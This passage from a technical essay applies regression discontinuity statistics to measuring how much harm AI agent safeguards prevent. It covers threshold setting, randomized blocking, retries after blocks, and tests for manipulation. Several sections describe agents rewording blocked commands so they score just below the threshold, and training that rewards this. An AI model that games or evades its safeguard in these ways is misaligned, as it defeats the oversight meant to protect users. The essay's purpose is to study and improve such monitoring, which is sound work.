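| 1 in 10,000 | 639,936 | 64 |

The number of harmful actions hardly changes, because for rare harms the precision depends almost entirely on how many the study finds. The numbers hold for independent actions and perfect labels. The clustering above makes them 1.8 times as large. If only one scored action in a hundred falls in the window, a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 requires a log of about 64 million scored actions even without clustering.

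Net harm takes more data to estimate than direct harm. In the worked example, fitting a line to the 4,000 sessions on each side of the threshold gives a standard error of about 0.63 points, so the 95% interval for the 1.2-point fall in session harm would just include zero. Halving the standard error would take 16,000 sessions on each side. An operator might therefore have a fairly precise estimate of the direct harm prevented long before it could tell how much of that harm happens anyway by another route.

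Grading the actions could take more work than collecting the data. At two minutes each, 640,000 actions would take one person more than 21,000 hours, over ten years of full-time work. A model could grade them all first, and people could then check every action it marks as harmful and a random sample of the rest. But if people check 10,000 of the remaining actions, each one represents about 64 actions. A single harmful action in that sample would add about 64 to the estimated total, which is as many as were expected in the whole study.

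## Why does the estimate hold only near the threshold, and what can it still decide?

However many actions reviewers grade, the marginal harm rate describes only actions that score close to the threshold. An operator will often want a bigger number, the harm that all the blocks together prevent. The expected number of harmful actions that a safeguard stops is the sum of the harm if allowed over every blocked action:

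total direct harm prevented = Σ m(Sᵢ), over all actions with Sᵢ ≥ c

The log contains every Sᵢ in this sum, but it shows m(s) only below c. The continuity assumption extends the curve to c, but not above it.

Take the worked example again, with a threshold of 0.80 and a marginal harm rate of 2%, and suppose that the safeguard blocked 20,000 actions in all. Here are two invented ways in which harm could vary above the threshold:

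| Score | Blocked actions | Harmful if allowed, steep case | Harmful if allowed, flat case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.82 | 4,000 | 80 (2%) | 80 (2%) |
| 0.82 to 0.90 | 8,000 | 720 (9%) | 240 (3%) |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 8,000 | 5,200 (65%) | 280 (3.5%) |
| All | 20,000 | 6,000 (30%) | 600 (3%) |

In the steep case, the highest scores go mostly to actions that are dangerous, such as sending credentials to a stranger. In the flat case, the score mainly reflects unusual wording. The safeguard prevented 6,000 harmful actions in the steep case and 600 in the flat case, yet the two logs would look the same, because the cases are identical below 0.80 and no action scoring above it ran.

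A marginal rate of 2% means that 98% of the blocks near 0.80 are pointless, but this does not hold for all blocks. In the steep case, 30% of all blocks stop something harmful. A low marginal rate may even mean the threshold is well placed. If harm is serious, an operator should keep lowering the threshold until the last actions it blocks are only just worth blocking, and few of those will be harmful. A marginal rate of 30% would be more worrying, because nearly a third of the actions allowed just below the threshold would do harm.

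Economists often don't discuss this limitation. In *Joint Inference for the Regression Discontinuity Effect and Its External Validity*, Okamoto (2025) searched 70 regression discontinuity studies from leading journals for the usual terms about validity. Of these studies, 67 discussed whether the estimate was valid at the cutoff, but only 26 discussed whether it applied elsewhere.

### Where to put the threshold

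The marginal rate is the right number for deciding whether to move the threshold slightly. Near 0.80, each 0.01 increase in the threshold would let through about 2,000 more actions. Of those let through by raising it to 0.81, about 40 would cause harm.

Whether that is a good trade depends on two costs. Let H be the average cost of a harmful action that runs, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. For an action with probability p of doing harm, allowing it costs pH on average and blocking it costs (1 − p)B. The two are equal when

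p = B / (H + B)

With invented costs of $5,000 for a harm and $20 for a needless block, the break-even rate is 20 / 5,020, or about 0.4%. At a marginal rate of 2%, allowing an action costs $100 on average and blocking it costs $19.60. Raising the threshold to 0.81 would add $200,000 of harm to save $39,200 of needless blocks, so the threshold should go down instead.

For direct harm, the log also shows how far the threshold can be lowered, because every action scoring below 0.80 ran. The operator can follow the curve down to the score where harm if allowed falls to 0.4%, for example 0.65, and put the threshold there. The log supports lowering the threshold by any amount, but raising it only slightly.

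Either move could change what agents and users do. Dong and Lewbel (2015), in *Identifying the Effect of Changing the Policy Threshold in Regression Discontinuity Models*, use the term "local policy invariance" for the condition that small moves cause no such change. One of their examples is summer school for pupils who fail a test. Raising the pass mark slightly would send more pupils to summer school, which might change the teaching or the mix of classmates, and so how much everyone there learns. Similarly, lowering an agent's blocking threshold would interrupt users more often, and they may start to override blocks without reading them.

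The harm from a needless block depends on what the agent does next. In the system described in *OSGuard* (2026), a blocked agent receives brief feedback and proposes a revised action from the same state. It has a fixed number of retries, and the task fails if the safeguard approves none of them. A needless block might delay the task by a few seconds or make it fail. Computing costs are probably a small part of B. In the *AgentGuard* tests, the average cost of a run rose only from $0.158 to $0.162 with the safeguard on. An operator could estimate B by measuring how much longer tasks take, and how many fail, after blocks that reviewers judge needless.

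### Net harm and rare disasters

The calculation so far assumes that blocking a harmful action prevents all of its harm. In the worked example, 0.8 of the 2 percentage points of harm prevented directly still occurred by other routes, so a block at the threshold prevented 1.2 points of net harm. That is worth $60 per block instead of $100. It still exceeds the $19.60 expected cost of a block, so the threshold should still fall, but not as far. If net harm prevented is also 60% of direct harm prevented at lower scores, the break-even value of m(s) becomes 20 / (0.6 × 5,000 + 20), or 0.66%. Blocks at 0.80 would stop being worthwhile only if about four fifths of the harm they directly prevented occurred by other routes.

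With 4,000 actions on each side of the threshold, the 95% interval for the marginal harm rate lies well above the break-even rate of 0.4%. The evidence for the net calculation is much weaker. A block needs to prevent about 0.4 points of net harm to break even, but the interval for net harm prevented extends down to about zero, so a block may prevent less than that.

A few disasters can also account for most of the average cost. Suppose 78 of the 80 harmful actions between 0.78 and 0.80 cost $500 each and the other two cost $180,500 each. The average is still $5,000. Another log of the same length, with the same underlying risk, would have about a 14% chance of containing no such disasters. The operator would then put H at $500 and the break-even rate at 3.8%, and conclude that the threshold should rise.

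There are too few disasters for more careful grading to solve this. The operator could collect a longer log, or estimate the harm of a disaster from incidents elsewhere in the company. It could also set a separate limit on the worst harms, such as those at the top of Anthropic's severity scale, and keep to it however many needless blocks that causes.

The severity of harm may also change with the score. If actions that score 0.95 are more likely to do harm than those that score 0.80, and the harm is also worse, multiplying the number of prevented harms by the average severity at the threshold would underestimate the safeguard's benefit.

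### Following the slope

The simplest way to estimate harm beyond the threshold is to extend the line. Dong and Lewbel show that the data near a cutoff identify the slope of the treatment effect there as well as its size. They need only a slightly stronger assumption than continuity, that the curves have no kink at the cutoff, and they point out that the usual regression methods already assume this. For direct harm, the slope comes entirely from the allowed side. The estimate for a score slightly above the threshold is then

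m(s) ≈ m(c) + (s − c) × m′(c)

where m′(c) is the slope of the harm curve as it reaches c from below.

The method has been applied to the Adams Scholarship in Massachusetts, which waives tuition at state public colleges for pupils with high test scores. Among pupils who barely qualified, the scholarship led 7.6% to choose a four-year public college over a private one. The slope was steeply negative, so the effect shrank quickly as scores rose, probably because higher-scoring pupils could get into much better private colleges. Applying the 7.6% to all the winners would therefore have overstated the scholarship's effect.

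A slope of zero just below the threshold doesn't show that harm stays flat above it. In the worked example, harm is flat at 2% just below the threshold. Extending that rate to all 20,000 blocked actions gives 400 harmful ones, but the steep case has 6,000 and the flat case has 600. Both cases fit the data and the assumption, because a curve can be smooth at 0.80 and still climb at higher scores.

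Slopes are also hard to measure. With a bandwidth of 0.04 and 8,000 actions, the 95% interval for harm if allowed is about ±0.6 points at the threshold. At a score of 0.90 it would be ±3.2 points, even if the true curve were straight. Okamoto provides a confidence band for the extended line that remains valid over any shorter stretch where the true curve is straight, so readers who trust the line only as far as 0.82 can use the band up to that score. For a safeguard, the slope is credible only for estimating the effect of moving the threshold by 0.01 or 0.02.

 

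The score also has to vary smoothly near the threshold, and it may not. *POLAR* (2026) describes a safeguard that approves an agent's plan if it scores at least 0.80, with higher scores being safer. The 979 approved plans had only four distinct scores, 0.81, 0.855, 0.99 and 1, because each score came from a category that people had defined in advance. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.805 would change nothing, but raising it just past 0.81 would reject 105 plans. The slope of a line fitted to such scores would depend on the numbers that the designers happened to give the categories.

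### Using more than one threshold

If some customers have a more lenient threshold, their logs show what happens when actions are allowed at scores that are always blocked for stricter customers. Cattaneo, Keele and colleagues (2020) developed this approach in *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs*, using data on student loans in Colombia. Students qualified by their rank in a national exam, from 1 (the best) to 1,000. The cutoff was 850 everywhere until 2008 and varied by region and year from 2009. The researchers compared the earlier students with later ones who faced a cutoff of 571.

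At rank 850, qualifying for a loan raised enrolment in higher education by 13.7 percentage points. Estimating the effect at rank 650 requires knowing how many of the earlier students there would have enrolled without a loan, but all of them had qualified. The later students at rank 650 had not qualified, and 70.6% of them enrolled. But at rank 850, where neither group had loans, enrolment was 14.2 points lower among the earlier students. Assuming the same gap at rank 650, about 56.4% of the earlier students there would have enrolled without loans. In fact 75.6% enrolled, so the estimated effect is 19.1 points after rounding, with a 95% interval from 8.0 to 33.6.

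The same calculation is shorter for agents because blocked actions do no direct harm. Suppose a strict customer blocks actions at a score of 0.80 and a lenient one at 0.90. Just below 0.80, allowed actions cause harm 2% of the time for the strict customer and 3% for the lenient one. At 0.88, the lenient customer's rate is 9%. If the gap between the customers stays at one percentage point, the strict customer's actions at 0.88 would cause harm 8% of the time if allowed. If the ratio stays the same, the figure is 6%. The data below 0.80 may help to choose between these assumptions, but neither gives an estimate for scores above 0.90, where both customers block everything.

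A constant gap is doubtful when customers use different models or do different work. *RAIL Guard* (2026) applied one fixed threshold to the output of several models that are now old. In coding tasks, 46.1% of outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell below the threshold, compared with 14.0% from Gemini 2.5 Flash. In customer service, the rates were 0.5% for Claude and 5.0% for Gemini. The comparison between two models can therefore depend heavily on the task, although these are failure rates, not rates of harm at a given score.

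Comparing dates avoids some of these differences, provided the agent's model and the safeguard's model stayed the same. A log from a trial period in which the safeguard scored actions without blocking any would be better, because it would cover the whole scale. The most credible comparison assigns customers to thresholds at random, since the gap between the groups is then zero apart from chance and doesn't have to be assumed constant.

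### Setting limits instead of guessing

Researchers who don't trust any single extrapolation can calculate a range of possible effects. Sun (2023), in *Extrapolating Away from the Cutoff in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, limits how fast the unseen outcome can change as the score moves away from the cutoff, then varies the limit to see when the conclusion changes. Okamoto and Ozaki (2024), in *Bounds on Extrapolated Treatment Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, add the assumption that the unseen outcome moves in only one direction.

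For a safeguard, the natural assumption is that the rate of harm if allowed never falls as the score rises. Every blocked action then has a rate at least as high as the marginal rate. In the example, the 20,000 blocks prevented at least 400 harmful actions, saving at least $2 million at $5,000 each, while the needless blocks cost at most $392,000. Counting only direct harm, the operator can conclude that the safeguard is worth keeping without knowing whether the steep case or the flat case is true. In general, every block above the threshold is worthwhile if the marginal rate is above the break-even rate and neither the rate of harm nor the cost per harm falls as the score rises.

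A ceiling requires a limit on how steeply harm rises with score. If harm can rise by at most 1 percentage point for each 0.01 of score, and scores are evenly spread within each row of the table, the blocks prevented at most 2,120 harmful actions. The range of 400 to 2,120 includes the flat case but excludes the steep one, in which harm has to rise by more than 4 points per 0.01 somewhere. The steepest stretch below the threshold is probably a poor guide to the limit for a good classifier, whose harm curve may bend sharply upwards near the top of the scale, so the ceiling is less dependable than the floor.

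The floor can also fail, because with a score like OpenAI's, the actions that fit the request worst may not be the most harmful. Okamoto and Ozaki suggest plotting the curve over a wide range below the cutoff. A dip there would cast doubt on the assumption.

Comparing two customers with different thresholds can sometimes give a ceiling without assuming a limit on the slope. If the lenient customer's actions are at least as harmful as the strict customer's at every score, the strict customer's rate at 0.88 must lie between 2% and 9%. That assumption might not hold for agents, since a customer may have chosen a lenient threshold because its agents work in a sandbox where they can do little damage. The lenient customer's rate would then be another floor, and there would be no ceiling.

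Sun also shows why a range can be safer than a single number. In a simulation with two cutoffs, the gap between the groups was not constant, but neither of the tests that Cattaneo and colleagues recommend detected this. A single estimate that assumed a constant gap would have been invalid. Sun's ranges showed a positive effect even when Sun allowed the gap to change three times as fast as it did in the observed data.

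### Randomizing near the threshold

All these methods replace missing outcomes with assumptions. The alternative is to collect some of those outcomes by randomly deciding whether to block actions in a band around the threshold. Statisticians call this a tie-breaker design. For example, a study of college aid in Nebraska gave aid to the top group of applicants, denied it to the bottom group, and randomly chose who received it in the middle group.

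Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, calculated how much this improves precision. If scores are evenly spread, half the cases get the treatment, and the outcome follows a straight line in each group, randomizing the middle share Δ of cases multiplies the efficiency of the design by

1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)

Randomizing every case makes the design four times as efficient, so it needs a quarter as many cases. Randomizing the middle half makes it 2.3 times as efficient, but randomizing the middle tenth makes it only 6% more efficient. For a safeguard, the main benefit of randomizing a narrow band is that harm can be observed at scores where every action used to be blocked.

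Suppose the operator lets a random 5% of the actions between 0.80 and 0.90 run, which is 600 of the 12,000 in the example. About 40 of them would do harm in the steep case and 16 in the flat case, a large enough difference to tell the cases apart in this range. But at $5,000 per harmful action, the harm would cost $200,000 in the steep case or $80,000 in the flat case, and someone would have approved it in advance. The experiment also wouldn't measure harm at scores above 0.90, which account for 5,200 of the 6,000 harmful actions in the steep case.

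The statistically best designs can be unacceptable here. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) proves that a design with two probabilities of treatment, one below a certain score and a higher one above it, is always among the most efficient. If the treatment is a block and the split is at 0.80, an action scored 0.99 is as likely to run as one scored 0.81. Randomizing only within a narrow band of scores is easier to defend. *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021) cites an early proposal to randomize only where differences in score are essentially arbitrary because the score is an imperfect measure. An operator could also restrict the experiment to actions it can undo, such as deletions with a backup, but the results would then apply only to those actions.

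If the score is noisy, some of this randomization happens anyway. The method of Eckles and colleagues can estimate the effect of realistic changes to a threshold as well as the effect at the threshold. With the same noise as in the earlier example, an action whose underlying value is 0.85 still has about a 5% chance of running, but at 0.90 the chance is negligible.

Randomizing below the threshold is much safer, because the actions there would otherwise all run. The operator could block a random 10% of the actions scoring between 0.70 and 0.80. Comparing sessions with and without a random block would measure net harm prevented across the range where, in the example, the operator is thinking of moving the threshold. It would not improve the estimate of direct harm, which the log already records at those scores. If there are 2,000 actions for each 0.01 of score in that range, the experiment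 would add 2,000 blocks and cost at most $40,000 in needless interruptions. The random assignment should apply to the whole session, since an agent that could get a new draw by resubmitting a command would soon get the command through.

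## When do agents or users who adapt to the threshold invalidate the comparison?

Adaptation invalidates the comparison when it moves actions across the threshold selectively, so that those just below it differ in harm from those just above. After a block, an agent may switch to safer commands and a user may write clearer requests. These reactions change which actions the safeguard scores, but the comparison remains valid as long as nobody can choose which side of the threshold an action falls on.

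### Influence without precise control

Lee (2008), in *Randomized experiments from non-random selection in U.S. House elections*, explains why people can influence their scores without ruining the design. Lee treats a score as the sum of two parts:

S = Z + e

Z is the part of the score that depends on a person's abilities and choices, and e is the part that depends on chance. In a scholarship exam, studying raises Z, while e depends on which questions come up and whether the student is having a good day. Students who work hard score higher on average. But a student whose Z is close to the pass mark is about as likely to score just above it as just below, so among students near the pass mark, who gets the scholarship is almost random.

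Formally, the density of scores for each type of person must not jump at the cutoff. The mix of types then cannot jump there either, as with harmful and harmless actions earlier. The condition fails if students know for certain during the exam which of their answers are right, because those who care only about the scholarship will then answer just enough questions to pass.

Lee and Lemieux give the example of a test with a 50% pass mark, where half the questions are trivial and only the abler students know that a scholarship is at stake. Those students check their work to make sure they pass, so the students who barely fail are all weaker ones, while those who barely pass are a mix of both. If the questions were hard, checking would still raise the abler students' scores but would no longer guarantee a pass, and comparing students just above and just below the pass mark would be valid.

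Lee applied the idea to elections for the US House of Representatives from 1946 to 1998. Candidates work hard to win votes, but nobody controls the exact count, which depends on things like the weather on election day. Lee estimated that narrowly winning a seat raised a party's chance of winning it again by about 40 to 45 percentage points.

Fraud would invalidate this estimate only if it were precise enough to determine who wins close races. Suppose one party can predict the true count and throws out its opponent's ballots only when it would otherwise lose. Its narrow losses then become narrow wins, so the districts it narrowly wins are no longer comparable to those it narrowly loses. If the party could tamper with most of the count but had to stop when 10% of the ballots remained, chance variation in those ballots could keep the design valid, however common the fraud was.

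Lee found that districts on either side of 50% looked similar before the election, but *Elections and the Regression Discontinuity Design* (Caughey and Sekhon, 2011) reports that bare winners of House elections from 1942 to 2008 had large advantages over their opponents in money, experience and incumbency. They were also usually the candidates forecasters had expected to win. A plausible argument that chance decides close elections is therefore not enough to establish that candidates had only imprecise control over their vote share, even with millions of voters.

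For an agent, e can be noise in the safeguard's model or the agent's inability to predict how the safeguard will score a command. An agent that becomes more cautious overall lowers Z, which shifts the whole population of actions without creating a jump at the threshold. Suppose a developer updates the agent in the worked example, where the threshold is 0.80, so that it asks before deleting anything it did not create. Over the next few months, the number of actions in each band next to the threshold falls from 4,000 to 2,500, and harm if allowed falls from 2% to 1.2% on both sides. The blocks just above the threshold now prevent about 30 harmful actions instead of 80, and the just-allowed actions still give a correct estimate of that number. An operator who pooled the logs from before and after the update would get 1.7%, which is a valid average across the two periods but not the rate for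 either version of the agent.

### Loan officers who could try again

The best-documented parallel to an agent that retries is a bank whose loan officers could change an application after seeing it rejected. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a major European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. A computer rated each application from 1 (the best) to 24 and rejected those rated worse than a cutoff. Loan officers could not override a rejection, but they could change the customer's details and request a new rating. They ran 442,255 scoring trials in all, an average of 1.83 per application.

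The officers had a financial reason to try again. Their bonus, worth up to 25% of salary, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. The average fee for completing a loan was about 20 times the extra fee for a rating one notch better, so getting a rejected application past the cutoff was worth far more than improving one that had already passed. On January 1, 2009, the bank tightened the cutoff from 14 to 11 and left the officers' targets unchanged.

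One application from May 2009, for a loan of €4,000, received a rating of 12. The officer raised the customer's monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950, which didn't change the rating, then cut the liabilities from €23,000 to €10,000, which changed it to 11. Next the officer entered liabilities of €19,000, got a 12 again, changed the figure back to €10,000 and booked the loan. The last four trials took less than two minutes.

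The same pattern shows up in the averages:

| | Cutoff at 14 (2008) | Cutoff at 11 (2009–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials, if first rated at the cutoff | 2.09 | 1.93 |
| Trials, if first rated one notch too low | 3.23 | 2.76 |
| Default at the cutoff rating, one or two trials | 7.09% | 7.83% |
| Default at the cutoff rating, more than two trials | 12.15% | 10.11% |

The jump in trials moved when the cutoff moved. Applications first rated 12 averaged 1.93 trials when that rating was good enough to pass, and 2.76 after the cutoff changed and it no longer was. Applications first rated 15 were further from the new cutoff, and their average fell from 3.23 to 2.73. If the extra trials had simply reflected messy paperwork among customers with a certain rating, moving the cutoff should not have changed these averages.

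Extra trials could still be innocent, since an officer might check the figures after a rejection and find a typing error. Berg and colleagues tested this with default rates. If officers were correcting honest mistakes, the final rating should be equally accurate however many trials a loan had, so loans with the same final rating should default equally often. Manipulation should make loans with more trials default more. Loans with more trials did default more at the cutoff rating, by 5.1 percentage points in the first period and 2.3 in the second. Away from the cutoff, where officers had little to gain, there was usually no clear difference. Before 2009, for example, loans rated 12 defaulted 5.7% of the time with more than two trials and 5.2% with fewer.

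Other evidence also favored manipulation as the explanation. Loans defaulted more often when the officer had rushed through the trials or had reduced the customer's liabilities or costs. An officer could reduce these by leaving something out, whereas adding income or assets required documents. The first rating helped predict default, but the change between the first and last ratings did not.

Officers might create part of the gap by correcting real errors selectively. An officer who looks for errors only after a rejection, and stops once the application passes, will correct the errors that hurt the customer and leave those that help. The final ratings of retried loans would then be too generous even if every change was accurate. The officer's motive hardly matters for a study of the cutoff, because correcting errors this way and entering false information both put unusually risky loans just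 inside it.

In the published version of *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) report that manipulation was widespread among loan officers and that the incentives behind it reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

Most of this did not appear in the bank's official records, which kept only the last trial for each application. Across all trials, 20% had a rating worse than the cutoff, compared with 13% of last trials. The researchers found the other trials in a separate risk-management system that archived every trial, which most officers did not know about. Since officers saw no reason to inflate their first attempt, the first ratings showed no suspicious surplus on the passing side, and the researchers could use them as a running variable, which they could not have done with the last ratings.

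### What agents do after a block

A coding agent has an incentive a little like the loan officer's. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a second agent reviews any action that would leave the sandbox. A separate agent does the review partly because the main agent's job is to complete the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

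Unlike the loan officers, agents also have instructions about what to do next. In both auto mode and Codex, a denial comes with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. Developers also limit the number of attempts, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* documents for Codex:

| System | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | The user takes over, or the process ends |
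| Codex Auto-review | 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, within one turn | Codex aborts the turn |
| OSGuard's test system | 3 blocked proposals from the same state | The task fails |

These limits stop an agent from trying forever, but each allows at least one more attempt after a block. None of the three systems has a published numeric threshold, so what follows applies to a hypothetical safeguard that has one.

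Retries do not automatically invalidate the comparison. Suppose a safeguard's score is noisy, and two agents each propose 1,000 actions that have an even chance of being just allowed or just blocked. The first agent submits a blocked action again, up to three attempts in all, and 5% of its actions would do harm. The second stops after one block, and 1% of its actions would do harm. The figures below show the number of attempts on each side, with harm if allowed in brackets:

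| Attempts in the data | Just allowed | Just blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt | 1,375 (3.5%) | 1,375 (3.5%) |
| Last attempt only | 1,375 (3.5%) | 625 (1.8%) |

If the log keeps every attempt, the two sides of the threshold match. Retries make the persistent agent appear more often, but equally so on both sides, because each attempt gets a fresh score that the agent cannot control. If the log keeps only the last attempt, as the bank's official records did, most of the persistent agent's actions end up on the allowed side. Retrying can therefore amount to precise control over the recorded outcome, even though the agent cannot control any single score. Using the just-allowed actions to estimate the harm rate of the blocked ones would then give 3.5%, when the true rate is 1.8%.

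Exams that people can retake create the same difficulty. In *Labor-Market Returns to the GED Using Regression Discontinuity Analysis*, Jepsen, Mueser and Troske studied an American certificate whose candidates can retake the test until they pass. Unlike earlier discontinuity estimates for the certificate, theirs account for retakes, using a fuzzy version of the design that they developed.

Keeping every attempt in the data can lead the operator to overestimate the total harm prevented. If the safeguard blocks a deletion twice and allows it the third time, the total will include two prevented harms even though the file was deleted.

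### Which way the bias goes

Keeping every attempt is also not enough if the agent can tell roughly what will pass. Return to the example with a threshold of 0.80, where 4,000 actions scored between 0.78 and 0.80 and 80 of them (2%) did harm. Now add 1,000 retried actions to that band. Each is a new version of something that the safeguard had blocked at a higher score, and almost none of the new versions land just above 0.80. The effect on the observed rate depends on how harmful the retried actions are:

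| Harm among the 1,000 retried actions | Harmful actions in the band | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 150 of 5,000 | 3.0% |
| 2% | 100 of 5,000 | 2.0% |
| 0.5% | 85 of 5,000 | 1.7% |

In general, if retried actions make up a share λ of the band and do harm at a rate r, while the others do harm at the usual rate m, then

observed rate = m + λ(r − m)

With λ = 0.2, the error is 1 point in the first row and −0.3 points in the last.

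The rate could be 7% if the new wording lowered the score without changing what the command does. Actions that first scored 0.85 probably do more harm than those that first scored 0.79, and rewording them would not reduce their higher rate. The rate could be 0.5% if the agent made the action safer, for example by deleting one file instead of a folder, and the score fell by less than the danger did.

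Either error would mislead an operator about how well the safeguard works. In the 7% case, the operator would conclude that the 4,000 narrowly blocked actions included 120 harmful ones instead of 80. The safeguard would look more useful because 70 harmful actions got past it. In the 0.5% case, the estimate would fall to 68 because the agent responded to blocks as its developer intended.

The upward error can be much larger than the downward one. The observed rate would fall only to 1.6% if all the retried actions were harmless, but it could rise above 20% if they were all harmful.

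A small error in the harm rate can still reverse the operator's decision. The operator should raise the threshold if the marginal harm rate is below the earlier break-even rate of about 0.4%. Suppose the true rate is 0.3%, or 12 harmful actions in 4,000. Adding 1,000 retried actions, 2% of them harmful, raises the measured rate to 32 in 5,000, or 0.64%, so the operator would lower the threshold instead.

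The limited evidence on real agents suggests that many retries are safer than the blocked action. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex, as used at OpenAI, found an acceptable way to continue after more than half of denials. In their illustration, seven of 720 reviewed actions were denied, and Codex then took a safer path four times and asked the user three times. They also monitor for attempts to game the reviewer but don't report how common these are. *OSGuard* was tested on 45 tasks with a model that is now old. Adding the safeguard made one unsafe run safe and halted another, but it also halted a run that would have succeeded, and most of the unsafe runs stayed unsafe.

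Those results describe retries in general, and retries that score just below a threshold may be more dangerous. If an agent abandons a risky deletion and lists the files instead, its second attempt will score far below 0.80 and won't enter the estimate. The retries that do enter changed the score only a little, and they are less likely to have removed the danger.

Retries can also be rare overall but common near the threshold. The four safer continuations in OpenAI's illustration are about half a percent of the reviewed actions. But if all four fell in the band around the threshold, along with one in a hundred of the other actions, they would be four of about eleven actions there, or more than a third.

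An operator can use the same test as Berg and colleagues, comparing retried actions with first attempts that got the same score. If the two do harm equally often, r equals m and the retries cause no bias, whatever the agent intended. In the example, the difference between 7% and 2% would be easy to detect, since its standard error is about 0.8 points if the actions are independent. For the test to work, the log must record which actions were retries.

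### Users who reword or authorize

Users adapt too, and when they adapt matters more than how much. A user who has learned that vague requests lead to blocks may start by naming the exact branch to delete. As with the agent that becomes more cautious, the safeguard then gives that user's actions lower scores from the outset, but the user cannot place an action just below the threshold.

A user who responds to a particular block steps in only after an unfavorable decision, like a party that disputes ballots only when it is losing. Codex lets a user approve a recently denied action for one retry. The approval covers only that exact action, and the reviewer takes it into account but can deny the action again. In other systems, the user may just tell the agent to go ahead. If the safeguard gives a score, the same command may get 0.84 the first time and 0.76 the second, because the safeguard's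 input now includes what the user added.

This can be a real correction, for example when the job on the cluster is the user's own. Authorized retries would then do less harm than other actions with the same score, and the observed harm rate would be too low. The effect is stronger if the operator counts only harm the user did not ask for, because a deletion the user has explicitly approved no longer counts as harm.

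Authorization can also lower a score without making the action safer. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that auto mode had allowed, it found that in most cases the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized. For example, a user who asked the agent to clean up a pull request had not agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. A hasty "go ahead" after a block could also lower the score, and the actions it lets through might be as harmful as those that stay blocked.

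If a user closes the session and makes the same request in different words the next day, the log will record it as a first attempt. Marking retries within each session will miss this retry, so the analyst would have to link sessions from the same user over at least a few days.

Some users avoid the safeguard's review by writing broad permission rules. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python". Such a rule removes commands from the log on both sides of the threshold, so it does not create a jump, but the estimate no longer covers those commands, which could be among the riskier ones.

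### Agents that learn where the threshold is

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules that people can anticipate and respond to. In a simple model, someone gains G from a favorable decision and pays k for each unit by which they change their score. An agent whose action would score s, above the threshold, will change it if

k(s − c) < G

and will change it no more than necessary. With c = 0.80 and G/k = 0.04, every action that would have scored between 0.80 and 0.84 ends up just below 0.80, while those above 0.84 stay where they are. The bank's loan officers behaved somewhat like this. While the cutoff was 14, applications first rated 15 averaged 3.23 trials, but those first rated 24 averaged only 2.63, presumably because few of them could be rescued.

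Researchers distinguish gaming, which changes only the score, from improvement, which also changes the outcome. A safeguard whose score depends mostly on wording is easy to game. If the score depends on what a command would do, the easiest way to lower it may be to make the command safer.

The model assumes that the agent knows the threshold and can predict its own score. Neither is true of an agent meeting a safeguard for the first time, but training could change that. Suppose a developer trains the next version of an agent on past sessions and penalizes it for every block. Much of what it learns may be general caution, which doesn't invalidate the comparison. But the penalty is the same for a score of 0.81 as for 0.99, and there is no penalty at 0.79. If a risky command is the quickest way to finish the task, training rewards the agent for writing a version of the command that scores just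 below the threshold.

Noise in the safeguard's score would partly protect the comparison. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03, as in the earlier example, an agent has to aim for 0.74 to keep its chance of a block to about 2% or less. Its scores will then spread smoothly across 0.80, with a few actions landing on each side by chance, and Lee's condition holds. The agent's own errors in predicting the score have the same effect. If the safeguard always gives the same command the same score, those errors are the only protection, and more training is likely to reduce them.

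A well-trained agent might also leave no retries in the log. At the bank, loans defaulted more often if the officer had run many scoring trials over the previous three months, even after Berg and colleagues controlled for the number of trials on the loan itself. They suggest that experienced officers had learned which changes would work and needed fewer attempts. An agent trained on thousands of past blocks could get a command through on its first attempt, leaving no earlier version to compare it with.

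## Can manipulation be detected, and what can be estimated in spite of it?

If agents steer actions to scores just below the threshold, the log should contain unusually many actions there. *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2007) builds a test on this idea and illustrates it with a doctor who randomly assigns heart patients to two waiting rooms, planning to give a drug in one and a placebo in the other. If some patients find out and switch to the room with the drug, it becomes crowded, and the doctor can notice this by counting the patients in each room alone.

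### Counting the actions on each side

For a safeguard, the count to check is the number of actions per unit of score, or the density, f. If nobody can choose which side of the threshold c an action lands on, f should not jump there. McCrary's test starts with a histogram of scores in narrow bars, none of which straddles the threshold. It then fits a line to the heights of the bars on each side, giving the nearest bars the most weight, and compares the heights of the two lines at the threshold:

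θ = ln f(c+) − ln f(c−)

where f(c+) is the density just above c and f(c−) the density just below. A θ clearly below zero means a surplus of just-allowed actions.

The test uses lines because simple counts can mislead. In the earlier example with 1,000 retried actions, there were 5,000 actions just below a threshold of 0.80. Suppose there were 4,000 just above. Those totals could come from either of these invented logs:

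| Score | Smooth decline | Surplus below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 to 0.79 | 2,625 | 2,500 |
| 0.79 to 0.80 | 2,375 | 2,500 |
| 0.80 to 0.81 | 2,125 | 2,000 |
| 0.81 to 0.82 | 1,875 | 2,000 |

In the smooth log, both lines reach the threshold at a height of 2,250, so there is no jump. Most agent actions are low-risk, and the number of actions may well decline like this as the score rises. In the other log, the height falls from 2,500 to 2,000 at the threshold, and θ is −0.22.

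A binomial test, which checks whether the two totals could come from tossing a fair coin, would flag both logs. As Cattaneo and Titiunik explain, it gives exact p-values even when the score takes few values. However, it is reliable only in a window so narrow that the slope hardly matters, and Cattaneo and colleagues note that there are often no clear guidelines for choosing that window.

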